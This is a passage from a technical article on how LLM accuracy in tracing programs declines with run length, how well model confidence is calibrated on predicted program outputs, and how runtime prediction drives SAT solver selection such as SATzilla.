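$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

When p is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles this length. Raising p from 99 to 99.9 percent allows runs ten times as long, although it adds only 0.9 percentage points to accuracy on a test of single steps. *Faith and Fate* (2023) used stylised examples of compounding errors to argue that transformers may be too limited for tasks made of many dependent steps.

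### Why pⁿ is often wrong

The formula assumes that the model performs every step, that each step has the same chance of a mistake, and that mistakes are independent. It also assumes that the model never corrects a mistake and that any mistake changes the output.

Steps clearly differ in difficulty. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) sorts the mistakes that reasoning models make when simulating code into nine categories, and there is no reason to expect every line of a program to be equally prone to all nine. Programs differ too. Suppose a model never makes a mistake on half of the programs and is 98 percent accurate per step on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 99 percent, but it gets 57 percent of the 100-step runs right, compared with 37 percent if it were 99 percent accurate per step on every program. The reason is that its mistakes are concentrated in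 the harder programs.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a different curve. A transformer produces each token by giving weights to the earlier ones, and they suggest that small errors in these weights accumulate over a long text. The model writes a wrong token only when the accumulated error passes a threshold. They assume that the error has q components, each normally distributed with a spread proportional to the task's length c. Accuracy is then the probability that the sum of the squares of q standard normal variables is less than q/(rc²), where r measures the noise. For q = 2 this simplifies to

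$$1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}.$$

The table shows the percentage of runs that end correctly under each of the three assumptions. The value of r is set so that the last column reaches 50 percent at the same length as the first.

| Steps | 99% accurate at every step | Half the programs at 100%, half at 98% | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 91 | 100 |
| 35 | 70 | 75 | 93 |
| 69 | 50 | 62 | 50 |
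| 100 | 37 | 57 | 28 |
| 200 | 13 | 51 | 8 |
| 500 | 0.7 | 50 | 1.3 |

When noise accumulates, accuracy stays near 100 percent and then drops quickly, so short tests can lead readers to overestimate accuracy on longer runs. Extrapolating from short tests would instead underestimate it for a mixture of programs.

Raju and Netrapalli tested their curve on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list or multiplying long numbers, with about 200,000 prompts and three models from 2025. The curve fitted well in almost every case, and they report that pⁿ did not. The results are better evidence for the curve's shape than for its cause, because a version in which errors accumulate more slowly fitted about as well. The curve failed completely only for ordinary addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers. When the prompt made the model follow a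 digit-by-digit method, its accuracy fitted the curve. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model otherwise switches between methods as the numbers get longer.

### Longer runs of the same program

In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) looked for the decline in more realistic code. Their benchmark, published in October 2026, has 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to programming contest problems. Each case asks for the program's final output on two inputs, one of which makes it run longer. Two more questions ask for the values of certain variables during the longer run, one partway through a loop and the other just after it ends. The models could not run code or use other tools.

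The table gives the percentage of completed answers that were correct. "Off" means the provider's no-reasoning setting, except for GPT-5.6 Sol, where it means the minimal-reasoning setting.

| Model | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | Variables inside loop | Variables after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
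| GLM-5.3, high reasoning | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high reasoning | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, off | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Across all four kinds of question, switching reasoning off lowered accuracy by 33 to 55 percentage points. All the models with reasoning did worse on the longer run and worse still on the variables. The test does not include the flagship models that the largest companies released in September 2026, so the best current scores may be higher.

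Chen and colleagues compared 2,397 pairs of answers about Python programs, where each pair used the same model and code but different inputs. In 528 pairs, the model was right on the shorter run and wrong on the longer one, and in 147 pairs the reverse happened, so accuracy fell by 16 percentage points. When they resampled the programs to allow for chance, the drop ranged from 12 to 20 points.

Losses outnumbered gains by far more in the settings with reasoning on (339 to 26) than in those with reasoning off (189 to 121). The net loss with reasoning off was under 7 points, which is roughly what one would expect if many of the immediate answers are guesses, since the success of a guess depends more on how predictable the output is than on how long the program runs.

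Chen and colleagues warn that these differences do not isolate the effect of length. A longer input can also send the program down other branches, produce larger numbers or require a longer answer. The questions about variables also require several exact values in a set format. The researchers tried to separate some of these factors with a regression that compared answers to the same kind of question. Doubling the run's length was associated with 5 percent higher odds of an error, but the interval ran from 1 percent lower to 11 percent higher, so there is no clear evidence that length matters within each kind of question.

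One reason may be that the number of steps a computer performs is a poor measure of how many a model needs. One of the contest programs reads a string of 0s and 1s and updates a running total after each character. The longer input repeats "01" 501 times, so the loop runs 1,002 times. The total is 2 after one repetition, 6 after two, 12 after three and m(m + 1) after m, so it ends at 501 × 502 = 251,502. A model that finds this pattern needs about as much work for 501 repetitions as for ten, while a model that traces the loop could make a mistake at any of the 1,002 steps.

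Other programs seem to allow no such workaround. Thirty of the cases use one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The best setting produced correct answers to 6 of the 120 questions about this routine, and the other six settings produced none.

### Number size, memory and branching

Artificial procedures make it easier to vary length without changing much else. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) tested 15 openly available models on 55,000 procedures. Each procedure gave the model two numbers and a list of 5 to 95 arithmetic steps to carry out. In one example, the steps are S₃ = S₁ + S₂, S₄ = S₃ − S₂, S₅ = S₄ / S₂, S₆ = S₅ × S₃ and S₇ = S₆ − S₄. Starting from 6 and 3, these give 9, 6, 2, 18 and finally 12, which is the answer.

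Average accuracy fell from 63 percent at 5 steps to 20 percent at 95. The formula pⁿ cannot match both figures, because 63 percent accuracy over 5 steps implies about 91 percent per step, and at that rate only about one 95-step procedure in 7,000 would be correct. The average covers strong and weak models and easy and hard operations, and the combinations of model and operation that remain accurate keep it well above zero, as in the mixture of programs above.

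Wrong arithmetic explains only part of the decline. The share of responses with a readable answer fell by about 25 percentage points between 5 and 95 steps, and models more often wrote out fewer steps than the procedure contained. Models that gave a wrong answer almost never followed it with the right one. This measure excludes mistakes that a model fixed before giving its first answer, so it doesn't show that self-correction is rare in general.

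Memory also affected accuracy, which dropped by 24 points on average when steps could use any of the last seven results instead of only the most recent one. The effect of number size is less clear, because repeated multiplication can produce enormous numbers even from modest starting values. Accuracy was only 4 points higher with starting values between 0 and 1 than with larger ones. It was about 35 points higher for procedures made up only of additions or only of subtractions than for those with only multiplication or division.

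Length seems to lower accuracy even when the numbers stay small. In one of Raju and Netrapalli's tasks, the model repeatedly multiplies a value by one number from a list and adds another, and the researchers chose the lists so that every value stays between −9 and 9. Accuracy still fell as the lists got longer. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) removes arithmetic by using finite-state machines, in which a table gives the next state for each current state and action. Accuracy there also fell as the number of actions grew.

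Branching is harder to separate from length, because a longer path through a program usually contains more decisions. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) counts a path as correct only if the model gets every branch right. Models without reasoning matched reasoning models on paths with fewer than ten branch conditions. When the researchers removed tags that marked the conditions, every model's accuracy on whole paths fell below 25 percent, while accuracy on individual decisions fell less. Small losses at each decision would have this effect, because one wrong decision makes the whole path wrong.

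Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DUET*, roughly estimate how many steps a written simulation remains useful for. They asked the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo to predict the correct output for programming problems described in words. The model either wrote code, which a computer ran, or wrote an outline of the method and simulated it in text. Simulation often did better when the code ran for up to about 100 steps, because it avoided bugs in the code. On longer runs, mistakes in the simulation outweighed this advantage. The crossover point depends on how buggy the code is as well as how reliable the simulation is, and it comes from an old model and 76 problems, so it doesn't establish a limit for current models.

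### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues examined whether an early mistake makes later ones more likely. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total and report the new total without writing out any working. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without a mistake.

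The accuracy of individual turns fell as the task went on. The researchers counted an update as correct if the model added the right number to the total it had last reported, so an earlier wrong total did not by itself make later turns count as wrong. The two remaining explanations were the growing length of the conversation and the growing number of the model's own mistakes in it.

To tell these apart, the researchers rewrote the earlier replies so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong replies rose, even though the conversation stayed the same length. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the earlier replies were correct, but still did worse when they contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict likely text continues a history full of mistakes with more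 mistakes.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each reply did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training rewarded correct results, and they worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Either could explain the difference. Removing the earlier conversation helped the models that did not reason.

If a single mistake makes the final output wrong, the effect doesn't change the chance of a perfect run, which depends only on how accurate each step is when all the previous ones were right. But the effect does concentrate mistakes in runs that have already failed, so an estimate of that chance based on average accuracy over all steps is too low.

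Models could add up far more numbers in a single reply when they wrote out their reasoning. GPT-5 was right at least 80 percent of the time on lists of up to 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet up to 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 120, while DeepSeek-V3 and other large models that answered directly managed no more than six. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would make about one per 10,000 steps. Addition is a favourable case, though, because a model can group the numbers and add them in any order, so the task needs few serial steps.

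Repeating each step and taking a vote can extend a run much further. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, which takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks. A separate call to a language model handled each move and received only the information needed for it, so no call saw a long record of earlier replies. The system sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If an answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right one wins with probability

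$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

If each answer is 99 percent accurate, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a million per step, which gives a 34 percent chance of completing the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of four raises that chance to 99 percent. The calculation assumes that the votes are independent, and voting cannot correct a step that the model usually gets wrong. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded replies with signs that often accompany faulty reasoning, such as a badly formatted answer. Their system completed the puzzle without an error.

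### What credence should do as the steps mount

A good reasoner's confidence in an answer it got by tracing a program should fall as the run gets longer, towards the chance that a trace containing mistakes still ends with the right answer. That chance is tiny if the output is a long list, but it can be substantial if the output is yes or no. For example, if a program only tracks whether a count is odd or even, two mistakes cancel out. With a 1 percent chance of a mistake at each step, the final answer is right with probability (1 + 0.98¹⁰⁰)/2, or 57 percent, after 100 steps. This probability approaches 50 percent as the run gets longer.

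The reasoner also has to estimate its own error rate. The table of curves and the results of Panda and colleagues both show that extrapolating from short runs is risky, so where possible the reasoner should use its record on similar programs that ran for about as long. It can often judge how long a program will run before it starts. *CodeSense* (2025) found that models predicted how many times a loop would run more easily than the values it would produce, probably because the number often appears in the code.

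Checking the steps of a trace makes its answer more credible, but merely reaching the end does not, since a trace with a hidden mistake also reaches an end. Suppose each of 100 steps is right with probability 99 percent, independently. If the reasoner reliably checks 50 of them and finds no mistake, its confidence that the whole trace is correct should rise from 37 to 61 percent. Agreement with a second, independent trace should raise it to 97 percent, even without checking, if two wrong traces give the same output only 1 percent of the time. That figure would be too high if the same confusing line tends to cause mistakes in both traces.

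The experiments on length do not show whether language models' stated confidence falls in this way. Chen and colleagues, for instance, recorded answers but no probabilities. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, did examine how confident models were in each token as they wrote out their reasoning. Patterns in these values separated correct from incorrect traces without any reference to the question or the text, and the clearest signals came near the end of the traces. This suggests that such confidence has some resolution, but it doesn't show that a model would state a suitable probability if asked, or lower that probability for a longer program.

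The paired inputs of Chen and colleagues could be used to test directly whether a model's stated confidence falls with its accuracy on longer runs. If GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning is well calibrated, its stated confidence in its outputs should average about 93 percent on the shorter runs and 77 percent on the longer ones. If it stated 93 percent for every output, the 16-point gap on the longer runs would add 0.16², or about 0.026, to its Brier score for those runs.

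## Measured calibration, and what happens when the instances change

Researchers need many predictions with known outcomes to test whether a predictor is right 70 percent of the time when it reports 70 percent confidence. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a study of models for code, points out that no finite test set can check every exact level of confidence. Researchers therefore sort the predictions into bins by confidence, such as 70 to 80 percent, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its predictions that are right.

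A *reliability diagram* plots this comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical one. A calibrated predictor's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident predictor's points lie below it. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If bin k holds $n_k$ of the N answers, with average confidence $P_k$ and a share $f_k$ right, then

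$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,|f_k - P_k| .$$

### An example with ten forecasts

Suppose a language model predicts the outputs of ten programs and states its confidence in each answer.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 1 | 10 points |
| 70% | 2 | 2 | 30 points |
| 80% | 2 | 1 | 30 points |
| 90% | 2 | 2 | 10 points |
| 100% | 2 | 1 | 50 points |

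With a separate bin for each level of confidence, the ECE is 0.26. With two bins, divided at 75 percent, it is 0.18. Average confidence is 65 percent and accuracy 75 percent in the lower bin, compared with 90 and 67 percent in the upper bin. With a single bin, the ECE is 0.10, the difference between the overall average confidence of 80 percent and the overall accuracy of 70 percent.

Wide bins let errors in opposite directions cancel, while narrow bins hold so few answers that chance alone creates gaps. If a perfectly calibrated model gave two answers at 80 percent confidence, the gap in that bin would average 26 points. Many studies use ten equal-width bins, as *Self-Consistency Boosts Calibration for Math Reasoning* (2024) does, while others adjust the boundaries to the data. Two ECEs are comparable only if the bins and the number of answers are similar.

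A model with a low ECE can also lack resolution, so *CALIBER* (2026) reports a second measure, the AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The example has 7 × 3 = 21 such pairs, and the right answer has higher confidence in 10.5 of them. The AUROC is 0.5, so the model's confidence does not help separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Its Brier score is 0.24, whereas a constant confidence of 70 percent would have given 0.21.

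### Stated spread in runtime predictions

A runtime forecast is a range or a curve, so it needs other measures. *Interval coverage* is the share of actual runtimes that fall within their predicted ranges, which should be about 90 percent for 90 percent intervals. The *log-likelihood* is the average log of the predicted density at the actual runtimes. It is the DistNet score with its sign reversed, so higher is better. It depends on both calibration and resolution, and it severely penalises a narrow forecast that turns out wrong.

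The random forests of Hutter and colleagues predict a variance as well as a mean. Each tree gives the mean and variance of the log runtimes in the formula's group. The forest's variance is the average of the trees' variances plus the variance of their means. For instance, if half the trees predict 10 seconds and half predict 1,000, their means in log₁₀ are 1 and 3, which adds 1 to the forest's variance.

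*Online Appendix for AIJ Article "Algorithm Runtime Prediction"* (Hutter, Xu and colleagues, 2013) gives log-likelihoods for these forests and for approximate Gaussian processes. The table adds a benchmark for each, which is roughly the log-likelihood the model would have had if it had given every prediction the same spread, equal to its actual root mean squared error.

| Solver and instances | Gaussian process | Same, with one spread | Random forest | Same, with one spread |
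|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniSat, all competition instances | −4.78 | −1.34 | −0.33 | −0.66 |
| MiniSat, random competition instances | −1.12 | −0.82 | −0.18 | −0.42 |
| MiniSat, industrial competition instances | −5.72 | −1.27 | −0.43 | −0.77 |
| CPLEX, varied mixed integer programs | −8.06 | −1.42 | −0.70 | −0.97 |
| Concorde, random travelling salesperson problems | −34.47 | −0.55 | −0.66 | −0.62 |

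The Gaussian process was badly overconfident. Its score on the travelling salesperson problems is equivalent to predicting a typical error of about 12 percent when the actual one was a factor of 2.6. Its runtime predictions on these problems were slightly more accurate than the forest's, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the overconfidence.

The forest did much better, but part of its success may come from the one-hour time limit. At least half of MiniSat's runs on the competition instances reached the limit, and the researchers counted these as taking exactly an hour. If the forest identifies a formula as hard, it can predict 3,600 seconds with a narrow spread and get an excellent score, however long the solver would have needed. On the travelling salesperson problems, where fewer than a tenth of the runs reached the limit, the forest's individual variances did no better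 than a single shared spread. On software-verification formulas, where no MiniSat run reached the limit, the forest was underconfident. Its log-likelihood of 0.20 implies a typical stated spread three to four times its actual error.

These scores do not measure how often runtimes fell within a stated interval, and neither do the likelihoods that Eggensperger and colleagues report for DistNet.

### Satisfiability classifiers

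No published study appears to compare the probabilities from neural satisfiability classifiers with observed frequencies. Accuracy does not measure calibration, because a network that classifies 79 percent of formulas correctly could assign its answers a probability of 79 percent or 99 percent.

The measurement would take little work. Cameron and colleagues tested their networks on 1,000 labelled formulas of each size. Splitting each set into ten equal bins would put 100 formulas in each bin, and sampling error would typically shift the observed frequency in a bin by up to five percentage points. Predictions of "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable" would be best plotted separately, since NeuroSAT usually assigns high confidence only to the first.

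### Confidence in predicted program outputs

A language model's confidence in an answer can come from its token probabilities, from a number it states, or from agreement between several answers to the same question. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) gives typical formulas for the first and third. Token confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Agreement is the share of ten sampled answers that match the answer being tested.

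The geometric mean has a serious drawback for long traces. If every token has a probability of 99 percent, the mean is 99 percent however long the trace is, while the probability of the whole sequence keeps falling. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that, on the related task of revising code, the lowest token probability in an answer was generally a better guide. Some of the scores it tested fell into only two or three bins, though, so even a low ECE would show little about how well they separate good revisions from bad ones.

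Measuring confidence by agreement between samples can have the same problem. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) tested language models on marking students' answers. All five samples agreed in 89.5 percent of cases, so those cases all got a confidence of 100 percent and the measure could not rank them.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) seem to have made the only direct measurement of calibration on program outputs, in *Open the Oyster*. They asked six models for an answer and a percentage confidence on CRUXEval and REval. REval is built from 154 functions and has questions about outputs and about what happens during a run. The table's average stated confidence and accuracy are calculated from the paper's published scores, though the accuracy is a close approximation. DeepSeek-Reasoner is R1, and DeepSeek-Chat is V3, which does not reason at length before answering.

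| Model | REval outputs: stated | REval outputs: right | CRUXEval outputs: stated | CRUXEval outputs: right | CRUXEval Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 95% | 97% | 98% | 98% | 0.017 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 92% | 88% | 90% | 66% | 0.257 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93% | 95% | 87% | 56% | 0.317 |
| Qwen3-14B | 94% | 95% | 92% | 50% | 0.420 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96% | 68% | 79% | 32% | 0.418 |
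| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 93% | 67% | 93% | 45% | 0.477 |

On CRUXEval, five of the six models were so overconfident that they scored worse than a constant forecast of 50 percent would. DeepSeek-Reasoner's average confidence matches its accuracy, but this is a weak test because a model that is nearly always right can achieve that match by always reporting high confidence. On the harder task of predicting which statement runs next after a given line in the REval programs, its average confidence was 93 percent and its accuracy was 73 percent.

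The figure that Wang and colleagues call ECE is the average distance between each predicted confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, rather than the binned measure. Lower is better, but a calibrated model that always outputs 70 percent scores 0.42 and would score 0.30 if it always output 100 percent, so the Brier scores are better evidence.

They also told the models to imagine their answer was wrong and then state their confidence again. DeepSeek-Chat's average confidence on CRUXEval outputs fell from 90 to 67 percent, almost exactly its accuracy, and its Brier score improved to 0.194. But on questions about whether a line of code would run, Qwen3-14B gave a confidence of about 50 percent after the same prompt, although it got 95 percent of them right, and its Brier score rose from 0.048 to 0.285. The prompt seems to lower confidence whether or not the answer is likely to be wrong.

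Evidence from other tasks is mixed on how well calibrated reasoning models are. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) finds them better calibrated than other models and attributes this to the way they adjust their confidence as they reason. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma found that a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 was regularly overconfident on factual questions when it answered first and then stated its confidence. Forcing it to reason at length before answering helped greatly. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning, the usual way to train such models, can worsen calibration.

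### When the instances change

Predicting program outputs is also the only one of the three tasks for which both confidence and accuracy have been measured on two sources of instances. Five models were 21 to 45 percentage points less accurate on CRUXEval than on REval. The confidence of four of them hardly changed, falling by no more than about 6 points, while that of Qwen3-1.7B fell by 17.

Qwen3-14B got 95 percent of the outputs right on one test and 50 percent on the other, which is odd because both use short Python functions. Differences in the prompts or in how the researchers marked answers may explain part of the drop. If so, the comparison makes the models look more overconfident than they were.

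Outside code, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar problem. Confidence was measured as the model's average stated confidence over the samples that agreed with the most common answer. The ECE was 0.18 on questions like those used in training and 0.31 on others. Further training on calibration reduced these to 0.10 and 0.18, so the improvement carried over to unfamiliar questions, but the error on them was still as large as the original error on familiar ones.

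For satisfiability, there are results only for accuracy, such as the sharp falls that Fu and colleagues measured on larger paired formulas and on new families. These results don't show whether the networks' confidence fell too, which would greatly affect their Brier scores. A network whose accuracy fell from 94 to 57 percent would have a Brier score of 0.245 if its confidence also fell to 57 percent, but 0.38 if its confidence stayed at 94 percent.

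A runtime forest is likely to remain overconfident on formulas larger than those it was trained on. Hutter and colleagues place each split at a random point between two neighbouring training values, so the trees' predictions differ more for a formula that lies in a gap in the data. But no split can lie beyond the largest training value. If a formula has more clauses than any in the training set, every tree treats its clause count like the largest one in that set, and the predicted variance stops growing with the number of clauses.

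A runtime model usually takes only the formula's features as input, so its confidence can stay the same when the solver version changes. No study seems to have measured the effect on calibration, but the difference between two solvers shows how large the error could be. On the industrial competition instances, MiniSat's median runtime was about two minutes, while CryptoMinisat's was at the one-hour limit. A model trained on MiniSat would make the same predictions for CryptoMinisat, with the same spread, even though CryptoMinisat's runs often took many times longer.

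For longer programs, too, the measured decline is in accuracy alone.

### Repairs and what they assume

Some repairs adjust the probabilities without retraining the model. *Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds by a constant T, which one chooses to give the best likelihood on labelled examples:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}, \qquad z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With T = 2, a confidence of 90 percent becomes 75 percent, and 95 percent becomes 81 percent. Using a single T assumes the model is overconfident in the same way everywhere. It also cannot lower a confidence from above 50 percent to below it, so it could not fully correct GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose stated confidence on CRUXEval outputs was 93 percent and whose accuracy was 45 percent.

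*Platt scaling* fits a second constant that can shift all the probabilities. Wang and colleagues fitted it on four fifths of the questions at a time and applied it to the rest. GPT-3.5 Turbo's Brier score fell from 0.477 to 0.246 and DeepSeek-Chat's from 0.257 to 0.202. Giving each model's overall accuracy as the probability for every question would have scored about 0.248 and 0.223. Scaling removed most of the overconfidence, but the adjusted probabilities had little resolution. The researchers note that these probabilities cluster together, which makes it harder for a developer to tell which answers to check. They also warn that scaling may fail, or add new errors, if the questions come from a different source.

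*Ensembles* average the predictions of several models and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. This assumes that the models disagree where they are wrong. But networks trained on the same formulas may all learn the same shortcut, and their predictions will then agree even where the shortcut fails.

*Conformal prediction* builds intervals from a model's past errors. Suppose a model has predicted the runtimes of 99 new formulas, and we sort its errors by size. If the next formula comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so there is at least a 90 percent chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8 in log₁₀, a prediction of 100 seconds becomes an interval from 16 to 630 seconds.

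The method works with any model, however poor, but it requires the old and new instances to be *exchangeable*, meaning that they are equally likely to arrive in any order. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022), which applies the method to monitoring systems as they run, points out that the guarantee holds only on average over instances. If four fifths of the formulas are random and the rest industrial, 90 percent coverage overall could mean 99 percent on the random ones and 54 percent on the industrial ones.

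A weighted version allows the mix of instances to change. It multiplies the weight of each past error by the frequency of such formulas in the new source divided by their frequency in the old. If easy formulas fall from 80 percent of the total to 20, and hard ones rise from 20 to 80, errors on easy formulas get a weight of ¼ and errors on hard ones a weight of 4. The method requires knowing these ratios or estimating them well, and it assumes that runtimes for formulas with given features are distributed as before. The weights therefore cannot correct for a new solver version, or for a family of formulas that never appeared in the old source.

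### Missing labels on the hardest formulas

All these repairs need labelled examples, and a satisfiability label usually comes from a solver. Suppose a classifier gives each of 1,000 formulas an 80 percent chance of being satisfiable. A solver given an hour per formula settles 600 of them and finds 480 satisfiable. The classifier looks perfectly calibrated on those 600, so temperature scaling or Platt scaling would not change its 80 percent estimate.

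Now suppose that only 120 of the 400 unsolved formulas are satisfiable, which is plausible because proving that no solution exists tends to take longer than finding one. The right probability is then 30 percent for an unsolved formula and 60 percent for the whole set. The true share can't be determined from the labels, which are compatible with anything from 48 percent, if none of the unsolved formulas is satisfiable, to 88 percent, if all are. The error is largest on the unsolved formulas, which are the ones for which someone would want a prediction instead of running the solver.

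*Confidence on the Focal* (2024) shows a related effect in hospital data. Ordinary conformal intervals were too narrow for patients selected based on their predicted length of stay, and a corrected method restored the intended coverage. The correction was possible because the researchers knew the selection rule and had outcomes for comparable patients. With timeouts, whether a formula gets a label depends on its runtime, which the features only partly predict, and there may be no labelled formulas comparable to the hardest ones.

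Runtime predictions suffer less from this problem because a timeout still gives a lower bound on the runtime, which survival analysis can use. A cautious form of conformal prediction treats every timeout as an infinite error. If 30 of 99 runs time out, the method can still give a finite upper bound that holds 60 percent of the time, but its 90 percent bound is infinite. At least half of MiniSat's runs on the competition instances timed out after an hour, so the method could not give a finite upper bound for them at confidence levels much above 50 percent.

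## Runtime prediction inside working solvers

No SAT solver is fastest on every formula, and one that does well on average may take hours on a formula that another finishes in seconds. *Algorithm selection* means choosing a solver separately for each formula, usually by predicting each solver's runtime and running the one with the shortest prediction. The predictions can be good enough for this even if they are poorly calibrated and wrong by a factor of three.

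Suppose three solvers would take 20, 300 and 4,500 seconds on a formula, and every predicted runtime is off by a factor of three in the least helpful direction.

| Solver | Actual runtime | Predicted runtime |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 s | 60 s |
| B | 300 s | 100 s |
| C | 4,500 s | 1,500 s |

The selector still runs A, the fastest solver. Errors of up to a factor of three can change the choice only if another solver's runtime is within nine times A's. If B took 60 seconds instead of 300, its predicted runtime might be 20 seconds and the selector might run it by mistake, but this would waste only 40 seconds. An error that all the predictions share, such as each being 100 times too low, has no effect because their order stays the same.

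### How SATzilla chooses a solver

In *SATzilla* (2011), Xu, Hutter and colleagues describe the selector they entered in the 2007 SAT Competition, a contest between solvers. They collected 4,811 formulas from earlier contests, ran seven solvers on each for up to 20 minutes, and fitted an empirical hardness model for each solver. They then tested every subset of the solvers on held-out formulas and kept the best subset. Removing a solver can improve the results, because the selector can no longer pick it by mistake.

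The version for mixed collections handles a new formula in five steps:

1. It briefly runs two *presolvers*, a complete solver for five seconds and a local-search program for two. The first alone solved 43 percent of the mixed formulas.
2. If the formula is still unsolved, it computes 48 features, with a limit of 60 seconds. The team left out slow features, such as those from linear programming. The average time was 3 seconds for random formulas and 14 for industrial ones.
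3. If the features take too long, as they did for 19 percent of the industrial formulas, it runs a *backup solver*. This is the solver that did best on such formulas during development.
4. Otherwise, it predicts each solver's runtime by ridge regression, mixing separate models for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas.
5. It runs the solver with the shortest prediction. If that solver crashes, it runs the next one.

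The fourth step uses a probability that the formula is satisfiable. Xu and colleagues call this a subjective probability and define it as the chance that a formula drawn at random from the same source, with the same features, is satisfiable. The classifier that estimates it was correct for 94 percent of random formulas, 92 percent of industrial ones and 70 percent of handmade ones. These figures exclude the one-third of the collection that none of the seven solvers could solve in 20 minutes, so accuracy on the hardest formulas is unknown.

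### Medals and scoring rules

SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze in 2007, when more than 30 solvers competed. Hutter and colleagues, several of whom built SATzilla, report that it won five more medals in 2009. It won these medals using ridge regression predictions that tended to be accurate only to within about an order of magnitude. Switching to random forests after 2009 improved its results further. *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT* (2011), by a different team, also describes SATzilla as dominating recent competitions.

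All the 2007 medals were for random and handmade formulas. The team had already used its three entries and had no time to prepare an industrial version. Xu and colleagues built one afterwards and simulated the industrial contest. The table compares it with two of that year's medal winners.

| Solver | Formulas solved | Average runtime | Competition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATzilla, industrial version | 87% | 346 s | 29,552 |
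| Picosat | 82% | 398 s | 31,484 |
| Minisat07 | 72% | 484 s | 34,088 |

SATzilla solved the most formulas in the least time but had the lowest score of the three. Each formula had a fixed number of points, shared among the solvers that solved it. One part was split equally and another by speed, so a solver that took 9 seconds got ten times as many speed points as one that took 99. Solvers also shared points for solving at least one formula in a series of similar ones. A solver therefore earned much more from a formula that only it could solve than from an easy one. This probably hurts a selector, because the solver it runs is usually also a competitor and takes a share of the points. The selector also loses speed points because it takes time to compute features.

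Xu and colleagues responded by training the models to predict the score instead of the runtime. This also made it easier to include local-search solvers among the main choices. They had avoided these solvers because they run until the time limit on unsatisfiable formulas, but a model that predicts the score learns that they score zero on such formulas. With this and other changes, SATzilla's industrial score rose from 98 to 112 percent of the best single solver's.

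Later versions of SATzilla predict which solver to choose. Zhang, Ghose and colleagues (2024) explain in *GraSS* that the latest uses *cost-sensitive* decision trees, which weight each wrong choice by how much running time it adds. Choosing a solver that times out over one that takes 10 seconds therefore counts far more than choosing one that takes 11 seconds. Another classifier predicts whether the features will take too long to compute.

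A rival selector that grouped similar formulas and ran a fixed schedule of solvers beat SATzilla in the 2011 competition, but SATzilla won again at the 2012 SAT Challenge. *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff, 2018) reports that the SAT competition banned selectors for several years to return attention to individual solvers, and later gave selectors a special track.

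### How much of the possible gain selectors achieve

A selector is worthwhile only if it beats the *single best solver*, the one with the best overall performance on the training formulas. The upper limit is an *ideal selector*, which always picks the fastest solver and spends no time deciding. (Researchers usually call it the virtual best solver.) If m is the average runtime, with a penalty for unfinished runs, the share of the gap that a selector closes is

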